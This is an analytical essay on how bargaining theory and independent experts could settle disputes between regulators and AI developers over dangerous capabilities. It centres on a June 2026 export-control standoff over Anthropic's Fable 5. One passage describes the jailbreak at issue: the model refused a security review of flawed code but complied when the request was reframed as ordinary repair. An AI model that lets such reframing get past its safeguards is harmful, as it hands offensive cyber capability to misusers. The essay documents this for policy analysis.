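# Trusted third-party experts in disputes between regulators and AI developers over dangerous capabilities

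## A dispute over a dangerous capability and the parties to it

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a pathogen. Governments have begun to test for the same capabilities, and they do not always agree with the companies on what the tests show. When they disagree, each side usually has evidence the other lacks and some reason to slant what it shares. One remedy is a trusted third-party expert, a person or body independent of both sides who can examine the model and report a finding that both have reason to believe. The theory of when such an expert helps comes mostly from economic research on bargaining between parties who know different things.

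The developer is the company that built the model and wants to release it or keep it running. The regulator is the public body that can permit, restrict or stop the release. They disagree over a dangerous-capability claim, which is a claim that the model can or cannot do something that could cause serious harm, with its safeguards on or off.

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce and Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, argued publicly over a dangerous capability. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day.

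### Three weeks in June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was released to the general public with safeguards. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange, intercept requests about hacking and most requests about biology or chemistry, and an older, weaker model answers those instead. Claude Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a small group of companies that defend critical software. In its launch post, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Because Fable 5 used the same underlying model, a failure of its safeguards could give the public access to those capabilities.

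Before the launch, outside testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to get past those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The outside testers included the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, the British government's testing body) and several private organisations. An external bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find, ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards that opens up a wide range of dangerous tasks at once. AISI's testers, however, made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period. Anthropic reported all of these results itself. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had also told the government about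 the planned release several times and heard no objection.

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the bypass that started the dispute. Its researchers discovered it while testing Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported. It is still unclear why Amazon was testing the model, but Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

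On Friday 12 June the government told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company; a source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. in which the company was given 90 minutes to comply and no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.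 The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, and by Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation by the department's export-control bureau of "diversion risks", roughly the risk that a technology ends up with people who should not have it. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc,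 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. By then the dispute had also affected OpenAI, a competitor. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that OpenAI had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model, at the government's request, to partners whom the administration approved.

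### Two accounts of the bypass

Fable 5 refused when the researchers asked for a security review of some flawed code, but complied when they simply presented the work as ordinary repair. The model has to find a flaw to repair it, and an attacker can also use what it finds.

Anthropic had a lot to lose in the dispute, as it was valued at $965 billion and had just filed to go public. In its statement of 12 June, it called the bypass narrow and said the technique had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said the government had offered only verbal evidence, and argued that recalling products on such grounds would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended, added the company's own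 retests, which found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the statement of 12 June had left out. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These retests are decent evidence, though Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests itself.

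The administration's account came mainly from David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post of 13 June. According to Sacks, a partner whom both sides trusted had found a way through the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the hole or take the model down, that Amodei "refused", and that the government then acted "reluctantly". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

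These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Sacks was describing the capabilities behind the safeguards, while Anthropic was describing what had got past them. Both could be right if the bypass exposed only a small part of those capabilities. Someone with the model, the report and a few days could have gone a long way towards measuring how much it exposed.

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the requests were defensive and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). This did not persuade the administration, which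 regarded her as a "radical Democrat", a source told Axios. Even a friendlier government could have pointed out that Anthropic had chosen her and had given her the report on which her published analysis rested. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the signatures are better evidence of what the profession thought about taking tools away from defenders than of what the bypass could do.

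As far as the public record shows, nobody independent of both parties helped settle the dispute. Anthropic and the government settled it through what Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls intense, daily talks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Amazon helped review the evidence, but it had made the complaint and was an investor in Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review of the decision had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece written during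 the standoff, argued that "we have no neutral way to settle it".

The outcome is hard to judge because the two sides settled without establishing, at least in public, who was right about the bypass. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. If Anthropic was right, users lost the model for more than two weeks and got back a slightly worse one, for almost no gain in safety. If the administration was right, the public had been exposed to a serious risk for three days, and the new classifier fixed the vulnerability.

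### What each side knew

Anthropic had the model, so it could run any test it liked, with the safeguards on or off. It also had the records of earlier tests and could search the customer traffic from Fable 5's three days online for misuse. It knew how hard a fix would be and what it was prepared to give up. The government had some technical knowledge too, because its own testers had worked on the safeguards before launch.

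The regulator had a different kind of information. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson said that officials never raised this in the conversations about the bypass. If so, the company was arguing that the jailbreak was narrow to people who also had another concern, which it could hardly rebut without being told of it. The suspicion may have been wrong, and it is unclear how the White House came by it. Officials also knew more than any company could about the state of the government's own defences. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that one official said the model had to stay locked down until the national security apparatus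 was hardened, perhaps within a few weeks.

The regulator's readiness to act also mattered. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. According to the White House, the administration had threatened Anthropic with such controls some weeks earlier, over a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic says that it cut off that access without any threat, so the two sides disagree about whether there had been a warning. A source familiar with the government's thinking said afterwards that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access, "this would have never happened". That may be hindsight, but Anthropic might well have paused the product for a few days if it had known on Friday morning how close the government was to a worldwide licence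 requirement. The government might also have settled for less if it had known how little the bypass yielded, assuming it did yield little.

### Three questions that the dispute ran together

In much of the argument in June, the parties misunderstood each other because they mixed a question about the model with one about the world and one about values.

The question about the model is whether someone using the Amazon technique could get Fable 5 to carry out the sort of attack that Mythos 5 can, or only to find bugs that any current model finds. Tests can answer this, within limits, and an expert with access to the model is well placed to run them.

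How much harm a capability causes depends on conditions outside the laboratory. The same capability does more damage when few defenders have patched their systems, when a hostile group already has access, or when no other tool offers the same help. Anthropic's point about rival models is relevant because blocking Fable 5 prevents little harm if attackers can get the same results elsewhere. The official's remark about hardening implies that the amount of harm also changes over time. A good technical examination of the model therefore provides only part of the information needed to estimate the harm. The rest includes intelligence that a regulator may be unwilling to share.

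Of the three disagreements, the deepest was arguably over how much harm is acceptable, which is a judgement about values. According to press accounts, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic replied that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that hundreds of millions of people should not lose access to a product because of a narrow jailbreak. A regulator that accepts no bypasses will block the model whatever tests show about a particular bypass. Experts have no special authority on how much harm is acceptable. In her post, Moussouris describes what the report contained and then concludes that the government should lift the controls. That conclusion draws on her views about the balance between attack and defence as well as her reading of the evidence.

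Since the dispute, Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easy the technique is to obtain. These are sensible measures, and they cover a good part of the first two questions. Somebody would still have to decide the score at which a government should pull a product.

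### The terms

Economists call a fact *private information* when it matters to the agreement and only one side knows it. Anthropic's unpublished test results were private information, and so was the suspicion about China. A party's *type* is what it privately knows about itself. A developer's type is mostly whether its model is safe or dangerous, and a regulator's might be how ready it is to act.

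A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns what the parties report into a decision and, sometimes, payments. A naive example is a rule that the developer files its test results and the regulator approves the release if the results fall below a set threshold. This gives the developer a reason to file flattering results. In June 2026, the United States had only part of a mechanism. A presidential order issued earlier that month provided for voluntary testing before release and deliberately avoided licensing, so the parties had to improvise once they disagreed.

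An outcome is *efficient* if the model is released exactly when its benefit exceeds its expected harm. Withholding a safe model is therefore inefficient, and so is releasing a dangerous one.

Three kinds of outsider can enter such a dispute. A *mediator* passes messages or proposes terms but cannot impose them, and may know nothing about the model beyond what the parties tell it. An *expert* examines the model and so has evidence that doesn't depend on either side's word. An *arbitrator* makes a decision that binds both sides. One body can combine these roles. How much force a law or contract should give an expert's finding is a separate question. The June dispute had no reported mediator or arbitrator. AISI came closest to being an expert, but its published work on Fable 5 predates the dispute. CAISI also examined the model, but it is part of the regulator's own department.

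### A running example

The following example uses invented numbers to make the later arguments easier to check. A developer has built a model and wants to release it. Release is worth 10 units, and for simplicity the developer receives all of them. Releasing a safe model still causes 2 units of harm, while releasing a dangerous one causes 20. The developer knows whether its model is safe or dangerous, but the regulator doesn't and thinks the two are equally likely.

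| | Safe model | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of release | 10 | 10 |
| Harm from release | 2 | 20 |
| Benefit minus harm | 8 | −10 |
| Efficient decision | Release | Withhold |

The table covers all three questions. What the model can do determines the column. The harm that follows is either 2 or 20, figures that are exact here but would be rough estimates in practice. How much harm is acceptable depends on the comparison with the benefit of 10, and the example gives a unit of harm the same weight as a unit of benefit.

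Not every regulator would use that weight. A regulator that counts each unit of harm *w* times as heavily as a unit of benefit will want to release the safe model if 2*w* is less than 10, so if *w* is below 5, and to withhold the dangerous one if 20*w* is more than 10, so if *w* is above 0.5. Between those values, the right decision depends on which model the developer has, so an expert who can find out is useful. A regulator would block both models if *w* were above 5 and release both if *w* were below 0.5, so in either case an expert's report on the model's type would be of no use, however accurate.

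The example makes the simplifying assumption that the harm falls on the public and not on the developer. A real developer whose model helped to bring down a power grid would face lawsuits and lose customers, but it would rarely bear all of the harm, and the simple version makes the difficulty easier to see. Release brings the developer 10 in either column, so it wants to release a dangerous model as much as a safe one. A regulator that cannot tell the two apart stands to lose something whichever way it decides.

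## Why bargaining under private information loses good agreements

Two parties can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both, even if neither is stubborn or foolish. When each knows only its own stake, each can get better terms by pretending to need the deal less than it does, and some good deals fail because both sides pretend. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can avoid this entirely unless an outsider puts in money or someone has to take part against their will. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller bargaining over a single object. A dispute over a model release has much the same structure, though it differs in some ways.

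### Buying permission

The developer is like a buyer of permission to release its model, and the regulator is like the seller. Permission is worth *v* to the developer, mostly in expected profit. The regulator accepts some expected harm when it grants permission. It values that harm at *c*, so *c* is the lowest price at which it would sell. A release is efficient when *v* is greater than *c*.

Developers obtain permission by making concessions, such as stronger safeguards, a later launch or access for fewer customers, because regulators don't sell it for cash. In June 2026 Anthropic secured the return of Fable 5 by using a classifier that flags harmless requests more often and by making promises about reporting and standards.

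Concessions are a less efficient way than money to compensate the other side. Some safeguards prevent more harm than they cost, but any sensible release would include those anyway, so *v* and *c* are best read as the figures with those safeguards in place. Any further concession costs the developer at least as much as it benefits the regulator. A month's delay, for example, may cost a month's revenue and do the regulator little good unless somebody uses the time to patch vulnerable systems. Economists call such waste money burning. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, treat it as settled that burning value only hurts the two parties in the kind of bargaining that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied, though they find exceptions under a stricter standard of truthfulness. Bargaining over concessions can therefore do no better than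 the theorem allows for bargaining with cash.

### The theorem and its conditions

If the two sides have independent private values with overlapping ranges, the theorem rules out any procedure that is at once efficient, truthful, voluntary and free of outside subsidy.

Values are *private* if each side knows its own figure and would not revise it on learning the other's. They are *independent* if knowing one side's figure does not help predict the other's. Each side knows only the range of the other's figure and how likely each value in it is. The ranges *overlap* if neither side can be sure beforehand whether a release is worthwhile.

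The proof also needs every value within each range to be possible, and the result can fail without this condition. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces a sale exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Fixed terms would also work in the running example if everyone knew that release was worth 10 and the regulator knew whether the harm would be 2 or 20. The regulator would accept terms that cost the developer 6 and were worth 6 to the regulator if the model was safe, and refuse them if it was dangerous. The running example is instead hard because the developer knows the harm and the regulator doesn't.

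A procedure is *truthful*, or incentive compatible, if each side does best by reporting its real figure when it expects the other to do the same. Myerson and Satterthwaite can limit their proof to truthful procedures without assuming that people bargain honestly. In any procedure, however much the two sides bluff, each could instead give its real figure to an assistant who bluffs exactly as it would have done. Neither side has a reason to lie to its own assistant. The procedure with assistants is therefore truthful and has the same outcomes as the original, so a proof that covers all truthful procedures also covers those with bluffing. Economists call this the revelation principle.

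The argument assumes that each side correctly anticipates how the other will behave. Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, drops that assumption and finds that the impossibility result still holds in a large class of models of imperfect reasoning. It can fail if people do not notice that they would profit by acting as if their private figure were different, but a company's lawyers probably would notice.

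*Voluntary* means that each side, knowing its own figure, expects to do at least as well by joining as by walking away (the participation constraint), though it may still lose in a particular case. *Free of outside subsidy* means that whatever the regulator receives comes from the developer.

### A case with numbers

Suppose that *v* and *c* are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both figures were public, the parties would agree to a release whenever *v* was greater than *c*. That happens half the time, with an average gain of 1/3. The average gain over all cases is therefore 1/6, which is the most any procedure can achieve.

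If the figures are private, a developer can claim a value slightly below its true *v*. It would then get the terms meant for the lower value and keep the difference whenever a release went ahead. To make honesty worthwhile, the developer's expected gain must rise with *v* at a rate equal to its chance of getting a release. Under the efficient rule, that chance is the probability that *c* falls below *v*, which is *v* itself. The developer's expected gain must therefore be at least *v*²/2, the sum of these increases from zero to *v*.

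The regulator has the opposite temptation, to exaggerate the harm. Its chance of agreeing to a release is 1 − *c*, and by the same reasoning it has to expect at least (1 − *c*)²/2. So the price of honesty is, on average:

- for the developer, the average of *v*²/2, which is 1/6
- for the regulator, the average of (1 − *c*)²/2, which is also 1/6

Together they need 1/3, but efficient agreements create only 1/6. Somebody else has to supply the other 1/6.

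The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule is one rule that uses such a subsidy. When *v* exceeds *c*, the release goes ahead, the developer pays *c* and the regulator receives *v*. Neither side's report affects its own price, so neither has any reason to lie. But each side gains *v* − *c*, the full value of the agreement, and an outsider has to pay a subsidy of the same amount.

Without a subsidy, the parties could use a procedure that Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed. Each side submits a sealed offer. If the developer offers at least as much as the regulator demands, the release goes ahead at the midpoint, and otherwise it doesn't. In one equilibrium of this game:

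- the developer offers (2/3)*v* + 1/12
- the regulator demands (2/3)*c* + 1/4

A developer with *v* = 0.9 offers 0.68 and a regulator with *c* = 0.3 demands 0.45, so they settle at about 0.57. With *v* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, the developer offers 0.48 and the regulator demands 0.58, so the model stays unreleased, even though releasing it would have produced a net gain of 0.1.

The two sides agree only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. The average gain is 9/64, which is 84% of the maximum. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can achieve a higher average gain.

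Cruder procedures do worse, though not by a lot. The comparison below is simple arithmetic on the same example.

| Procedure | Average gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient rule with a subsidy of 1/6 | 1/6 (before the subsidy) | 100% |
| Sealed offers, split the difference | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed terms worth 1/2, which either side may refuse | 1/8 | 75% |
| Regulator makes one demand, take it or leave it | 1/8 | 75% |
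| Regulator decides alone, knowing only *c* | 1/8 | 75% |

The government's demand of 12 June, which Anthropic says gave it 90 minutes to comply, was close to the fourth of these procedures. A regulator that can make only one demand will ask for more than it needs, because it is willing to lose some deals to get better terms on the rest. In the example, a regulator with *c* = 0.5 asks for 0.75 and turns away a developer with *v* = 0.7.

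### Which agreements go missing

Under the sealed-offer procedure, 44% of the worthwhile agreements fail, but this loses only 16% of the possible gain because most of the failures are agreements that were barely worth having. The lost agreements would have been worth 0.12 on average, compared with 0.5 for those that are reached.

The bargaining tactics explain part of this. Both sides shade their offers, the developer downwards and the regulator upwards. In the equilibrium above, the combined shading is 1/6 plus a third of the gap between *v* and *c*. If the gap is smaller than 1/4, the shading exceeds it and the two sides fail to agree.

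A designer who started from scratch would give up the same agreements. In the uniform case, allowing an agreement with a gap of *d* between *v* and *c* adds 2*d* − 1 to the procedure's budget after the rewards for honesty are paid. That number is negative whenever *d* is below 1/2, so agreements with wide gaps have to fund those with narrow ones. Agreements with the smallest gaps reduce the budget most and are worth the least, so the designer excludes those first and stops when the budget balances, which happens once all agreements with gaps below 1/4 are excluded.

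This is fairly good news for AI releases, because the worthwhile models that the procedure keeps off the market are the ones whose benefits only just outweigh their harms. It also never releases a model when *c* is greater than *v*. But if the range from 0 to 1 stands for tens of billions of dollars, even a gap of 0.2 is worth billions. The pattern also depends on the distributions, and under other distributions the procedure can block agreements that would have produced large gains.

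The calculation assumes that a failed negotiation ends for good. In practice, if the developer offers 0.48 and the regulator demands 0.58, both sides may suspect that a deal was possible and try again. Van Damme and Lang (2024) point out in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* that parties who foresee renegotiation might not accept an inefficient procedure. Or they might accept it and hold back in the first round. Either way, much of the loss in real disputes probably takes the form of delay. Fable 5, for example, came back, but that took from 12 June to 1 July.

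### How much can go missing

Losses might be larger under other distributions than in the uniform case, and for decades nobody knew how large they could get. *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021) gave the first proof that a voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can always secure some fixed share of the maximum gain, whatever the distributions of *v* and *c*. The proven share was 10%, or about 12% with refinement. Later work raised it to 31.7%, and a known example shows that no such procedure can guarantee more than 73.6%.

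*Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, a June 2026 preprint by Liu, Qin and colleagues, closed the gap. It proves that the best feasible procedure always achieves at least half of the maximum gain, and it constructs a family of distributions for which the best procedure's share comes arbitrarily close to half. The proof describes a step-by-step method for building a procedure that meets the guarantee. It then shows that if the method failed on any problem, it would also fail on a smaller one, which is impossible because there would have to be a smallest problem on which it fails.

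A preprint can contain mistakes, but two later papers also reach the one-half bound. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) proves it for markets that match many buyers with many sellers, including the special case of one buyer and one seller. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends it to a wide class of more complicated markets.

A guarantee of half is better than nothing, but it applies to the best procedure for a given pair of distributions, and a designer would need to know those distributions to find it. Liu and colleagues describe such procedures as often complex and brittle. When a model has capabilities that no earlier model had, nobody has a good record of how regulators' harm estimates are distributed, so designing a procedure to fit that distribution seems infeasible.

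Simple procedures need less information but have weaker guarantees. The simplest is to publish fixed terms for release and let either side refuse them. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), a survey, reports that fixed terms secure at least half of the maximum gain if the regulator's median figure is no higher than the developer's and the price lies between the two medians. Without that condition there is no guarantee, and with some distributions any fixed price captures almost none of the gain. Roughly, standard terms should work reasonably well for models that are usually worth releasing, but they could do very badly for models that usually aren't, where a regulator needs to pick out a few good exceptions. Models with the most dangerous capabilities may well belong to the second group.

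### How well a release dispute fits

The weakest part of applying bargaining theory to these disputes is the assumption of private values, which means that neither side's information would change the other's valuation. A developer that has tested its model for months knows things about the harm that should change the regulator's estimate of *c*. That makes the problem harder, and better bargaining rules do not solve it.

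It is also doubtful that the two sides' estimates are independent, since both depend partly on the same model and the same tests. A textbook account, *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, notes that Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showed in 1992 that the result depends on how information is distributed. When the two estimates are correlated, a procedure can in principle use each side's report to check the other's. But the schemes economists have built on this idea tend to need large side bets, which are hard to imagine between a government and a company.

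In some disputes both sides know that an agreement would be better than a standoff, and argue only about the terms. That may have been true in late June, when Anthropic wanted its product back and the government had already begun to ease the controls. In such cases the ranges no longer overlap in the way the theorem requires, and efficient procedures exist. But van Damme and Lang show that if the parties can trade concessions one for one, and any combination of their private figures is possible, no efficient procedure can give a side a better expected result for minding a standoff less. The reason is simplest when the figures are independent. If a company got better terms by claiming that it could wait, every company would make the claim. So a regulator using an efficient procedure would have to offer much the same terms to a company that is running out of cash as to one that isn't.

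A release also doesn't have to be all or nothing. The same textbook account reports a 1991 result by McAfee in which the theorem can fail when the parties trade a continuous quantity. Access to a model is something like a quantity, since a developer can give it to ten customers or ten million. An earlier version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* adds that McAfee's result relies on large expected gains and on a third party who knows nothing about either side and helps only by covering any shortfall in the payments.

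Myerson and Satterthwaite also considered two sides who can deal only through a profit-maximising broker. In the uniform case, the broker allows only agreements in which *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2. Half of the possible gain is then lost, and the broker keeps half of what remains.

Finally, the theorem assumes that neither side is averse to risk. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a strong enough effect on how they value the deal. These conditions could hold for a start-up with one product, but they are less plausible for a government or a company valued at nearly a trillion dollars.

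### What compulsion can and cannot do

Unlike buyers and sellers, governments can make participation compulsory. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that a procedure can get truthful reports and an efficient outcome without a subsidy if nobody can walk away. Myerson and Satterthwaite were responding to that result, concerned that someone who already knows their own valuation may expect to lose by taking part.

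In the uniform example, a levy of 1/6 on every developer, whether or not its model is released, would cover the VCG rule's average shortfall. With the payments that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet devised, the budget would balance every time. All the worthwhile releases would go ahead, and no others. But a developer with value *v* would expect to gain *v*²/2 − 1/6, which is negative if *v* is below about 0.58, so more than half of developers would stay out if they could. The regulator never expects to lose, so the law would only have to require the developer to take part.

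An ordinary licensing law forbids release without permission, but the developer can still drop its application and keep the model to itself. It then gains nothing and loses nothing, like a buyer in the theorem who declines to trade. To avoid the theorem's result, a government must be able to leave some developers worse off than if they had never applied. A levy does that, and so would a penalty for refusing to negotiate.

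The power to command is not enough by itself either. A regulator that knows only *c* and decides alone will permit a release when *c* is below 1/2, the average value of *v*. As the table shows, this achieves 75% of the maximum, less than the best voluntary bargaining. It also sometimes permits a release that is worth less than the harm, a mistake that voluntary bargaining avoids. Compulsion is useful when it supports a procedure that gets the developer to reveal what it knows, but otherwise it mostly replaces one kind of error with another.

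The payments also pose a practical problem, because they keep a regulator honest only if it cares about receiving them. Officials do not personally receive the money, and an agency that fears blame for a disaster may exaggerate the harm whatever the rule pays it.

Much of the resistance to compulsion would disappear if the parties agreed to the procedure early enough. Before a developer has trained a model, it doesn't know its own *v*. If the two sides split the levy of 1/6, each has an expected gain of 1/12, so both should be willing to sign. A contract or a law would have to bind them later, when some of them learn that their figure is unfavorable. This is a good argument for settling how to handle disputes before there is a disagreement about a particular model.

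### What happens if nobody agrees

So far the fallback has been no release. If the law allows release by default, the regulator has to buy restraint, which is worth *c* to it, from a developer that values release at *v*. In the uniform case the threshold is the same, and the parties agree to withhold a model only when *c* exceeds *v* by at least 1/4. However, a default of no release keeps some mildly beneficial models off the market, while a default of release leaves some mildly harmful ones on it. A regulator that gives extra weight to harm will prefer a default of no release.

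The default changed partway through the dispute, in June 2026. Until 12 June, Anthropic needed no licence and officials had to persuade it to act, but after Lutnick's letter Anthropic had to persuade the officials.

Both of these defaults give one side all of the initial rights, which is the hardest case. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) shows that a voluntary procedure without a subsidy can give a jointly owned asset to the partner who values it most, provided that no partner starts with too large a share. *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Blumrosen and Dobzinski, 2018) shows that if a procedure of the kind it studies can guarantee some fraction of the maximum value with a single owner, that fraction is also achievable with divided ownership.

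This applies to a release if we treat the decision as the asset and suppose that the model is released with probability *r* if talks fail. If both sides' figures are uniformly distributed, full efficiency is possible when *r* is between about 0.21 and 0.79. At *r* = 1/2, the rewards needed to keep both sides honest total 1/12, half of the 1/6 that is available. Smaller rewards are enough because neither side knows whether it will buy or sell. A developer that exaggerates *v* may have to buy the regulator's half at an inflated price, and one that understates it may sell its own half for too little.

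No government will settle a dispute over a dangerous model by tossing a coin, but an arbitrator whose decision neither side can predict might affect the bargaining beforehand in a similar way. A restricted release is a more natural compromise, though it fits the mathematics less well, because half the access need not mean half the benefit or half the harm. Giving only vetted security firms access might bring most of the benefit with little of the danger. But if someone stole the model from one of those firms, the public could face all of the danger at once.

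### Voluntary and compulsory schemes

The conditions about information are the same whatever a scheme's legal form, because a developer knows as much about its model under a licensing law as under a voluntary scheme. The legal form does affect what happens if the parties fail to agree and how free they are to refuse.

| | Voluntary testing | Licensing law | Licensing law with a levy |
|---|---|---|---|
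| If talks fail | Release | No release | No release, and the levy is still due |
| Can the developer refuse without loss? | Yes | Yes, by not releasing | No |
| Money to reward honesty | Usually none | Usually none | The levy |
| Is full efficiency ruled out? | Yes | Yes | No |

Few schemes fit neatly into one column. The American arrangement in June was voluntary on paper, but the government could impose export controls on a company that refused a request. Such a threat works like the levy, because it leaves the developer worse off if it refuses. In the uniform case, full efficiency becomes possible in principle once that loss is at least 1/6. But the threat has to be credible before the developer refuses, and it has to come with a procedure that rewards honest reports. In June there was no such procedure, and the two sides could not agree afterwards on whether the government had made an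 earlier threat.

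## When only the developer knows how dangerous the model is

In the bargaining problem above, each side hides only what a deal is worth to itself. But a developer may also know something about the harm the regulator should expect from the deal. If it found that its model could break into a power grid's control systems and told the regulator, the regulator would raise its estimate of that harm. Economists call values *interdependent* when one side's private information changes what the deal is worth to the other.

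### Why the regulator blocks every model

In the running example, a regulator that thinks harms of 2 and 20 are equally likely expects a harm of 11. The benefit is only 10, so releasing every model would lose an average of 1 per model, and the regulator is right, given what it knows, to block them all. But half of the blocked models are safe, and each of those would have produced a net gain of 8. Blocking them all therefore forgoes an average of 4 per model, which is everything a fully informed regulator could have gained.

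Talking does not help, because a developer with a dangerous model also wants the 10 and will give the same assurances as one with a safe model.

Concessions do little better, even if they pass value to the regulator without waste. Either kind of developer would give up at most 10, and the regulator needs 11 to cover the harm it expects from the two together. If it demanded exactly 10, neither kind would gain anything from release, and the regulator would be relying on the owners of dangerous models to withdraw out of goodwill. If a dangerous model is worth slightly more to its owner, say 11, as it might be if it is more capable, only developers of dangerous models would accept a demand between 10 and 11.

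Strict terms can screen out dangerous models only if developers with safe models gain more from release. Liability could create that difference. If developers had to pay for a tenth of the harm they cause, release would be worth 9.8 to a developer with a safe model and 8 to one with a dangerous model, so only the first would accept a charge of 9. This works if the charge is in cash. If the terms instead impose delays and lost customers, which benefit nobody, they must destroy at least 8 units of value to deter developers with dangerous models, and that is all the value that releasing a safe model creates.

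The regulator's decision is also very sensitive to its beliefs. It blocks every model if it thinks the chance that a model is safe is below 5/9, or about 56%, and releases every model if it thinks the chance is higher. A slightly more optimistic regulator, at 60%, therefore releases every model, including the 40% that are dangerous. Each dangerous model causes a net loss of 10, so the average loss is again 4.

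### Used cars and hidden strength

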